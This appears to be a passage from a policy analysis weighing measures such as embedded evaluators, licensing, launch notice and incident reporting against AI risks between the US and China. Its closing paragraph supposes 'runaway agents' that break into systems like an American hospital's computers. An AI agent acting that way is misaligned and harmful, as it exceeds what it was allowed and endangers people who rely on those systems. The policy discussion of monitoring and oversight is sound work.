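| Embedded evaluators | Make claims easier to check | May spot weak security | Can check tests and logs |
| Government restraint | Eases fear of military use | Little help | Little help |
| Licensing | Allows a delay | Can require better security | Strong if it covers tests |
| Allied project | Allows a delay, but may frighten a rival | Strongest protection, though spies remain a risk | Puts tests under direct supervision |

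Advance notice of launches and independent evaluators would work well together. The notice would prevent a surprise at a bad moment, and the evaluators would make it harder for a firm to exaggerate or for a rival to imagine the worst. But if Beijing believed the model was as powerful as the firm claimed and feared what Washington would do with it, only restraint or a slower pace would help much.

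Leaks are the hardest case. Licensing or a joint project could make theft less likely, and a reporting rule would let Washington learn of it sooner, but none of these measures could get a copied file back. If the weights were on the open internet, an early warning would at least give both countries more time to repair vulnerable systems.

The less demanding remedies would help most with runaway agents. A firm that monitored its tests, reported incidents within a day and had an engineer ready to answer foreign investigators could shorten the period in which a government knows where an attack came from but not why. Neither government would have to limit its AI or reveal how its best models work. Both have a reason to want these measures, since a Chinese company's agent could just as easily get into an American hospital's computers.
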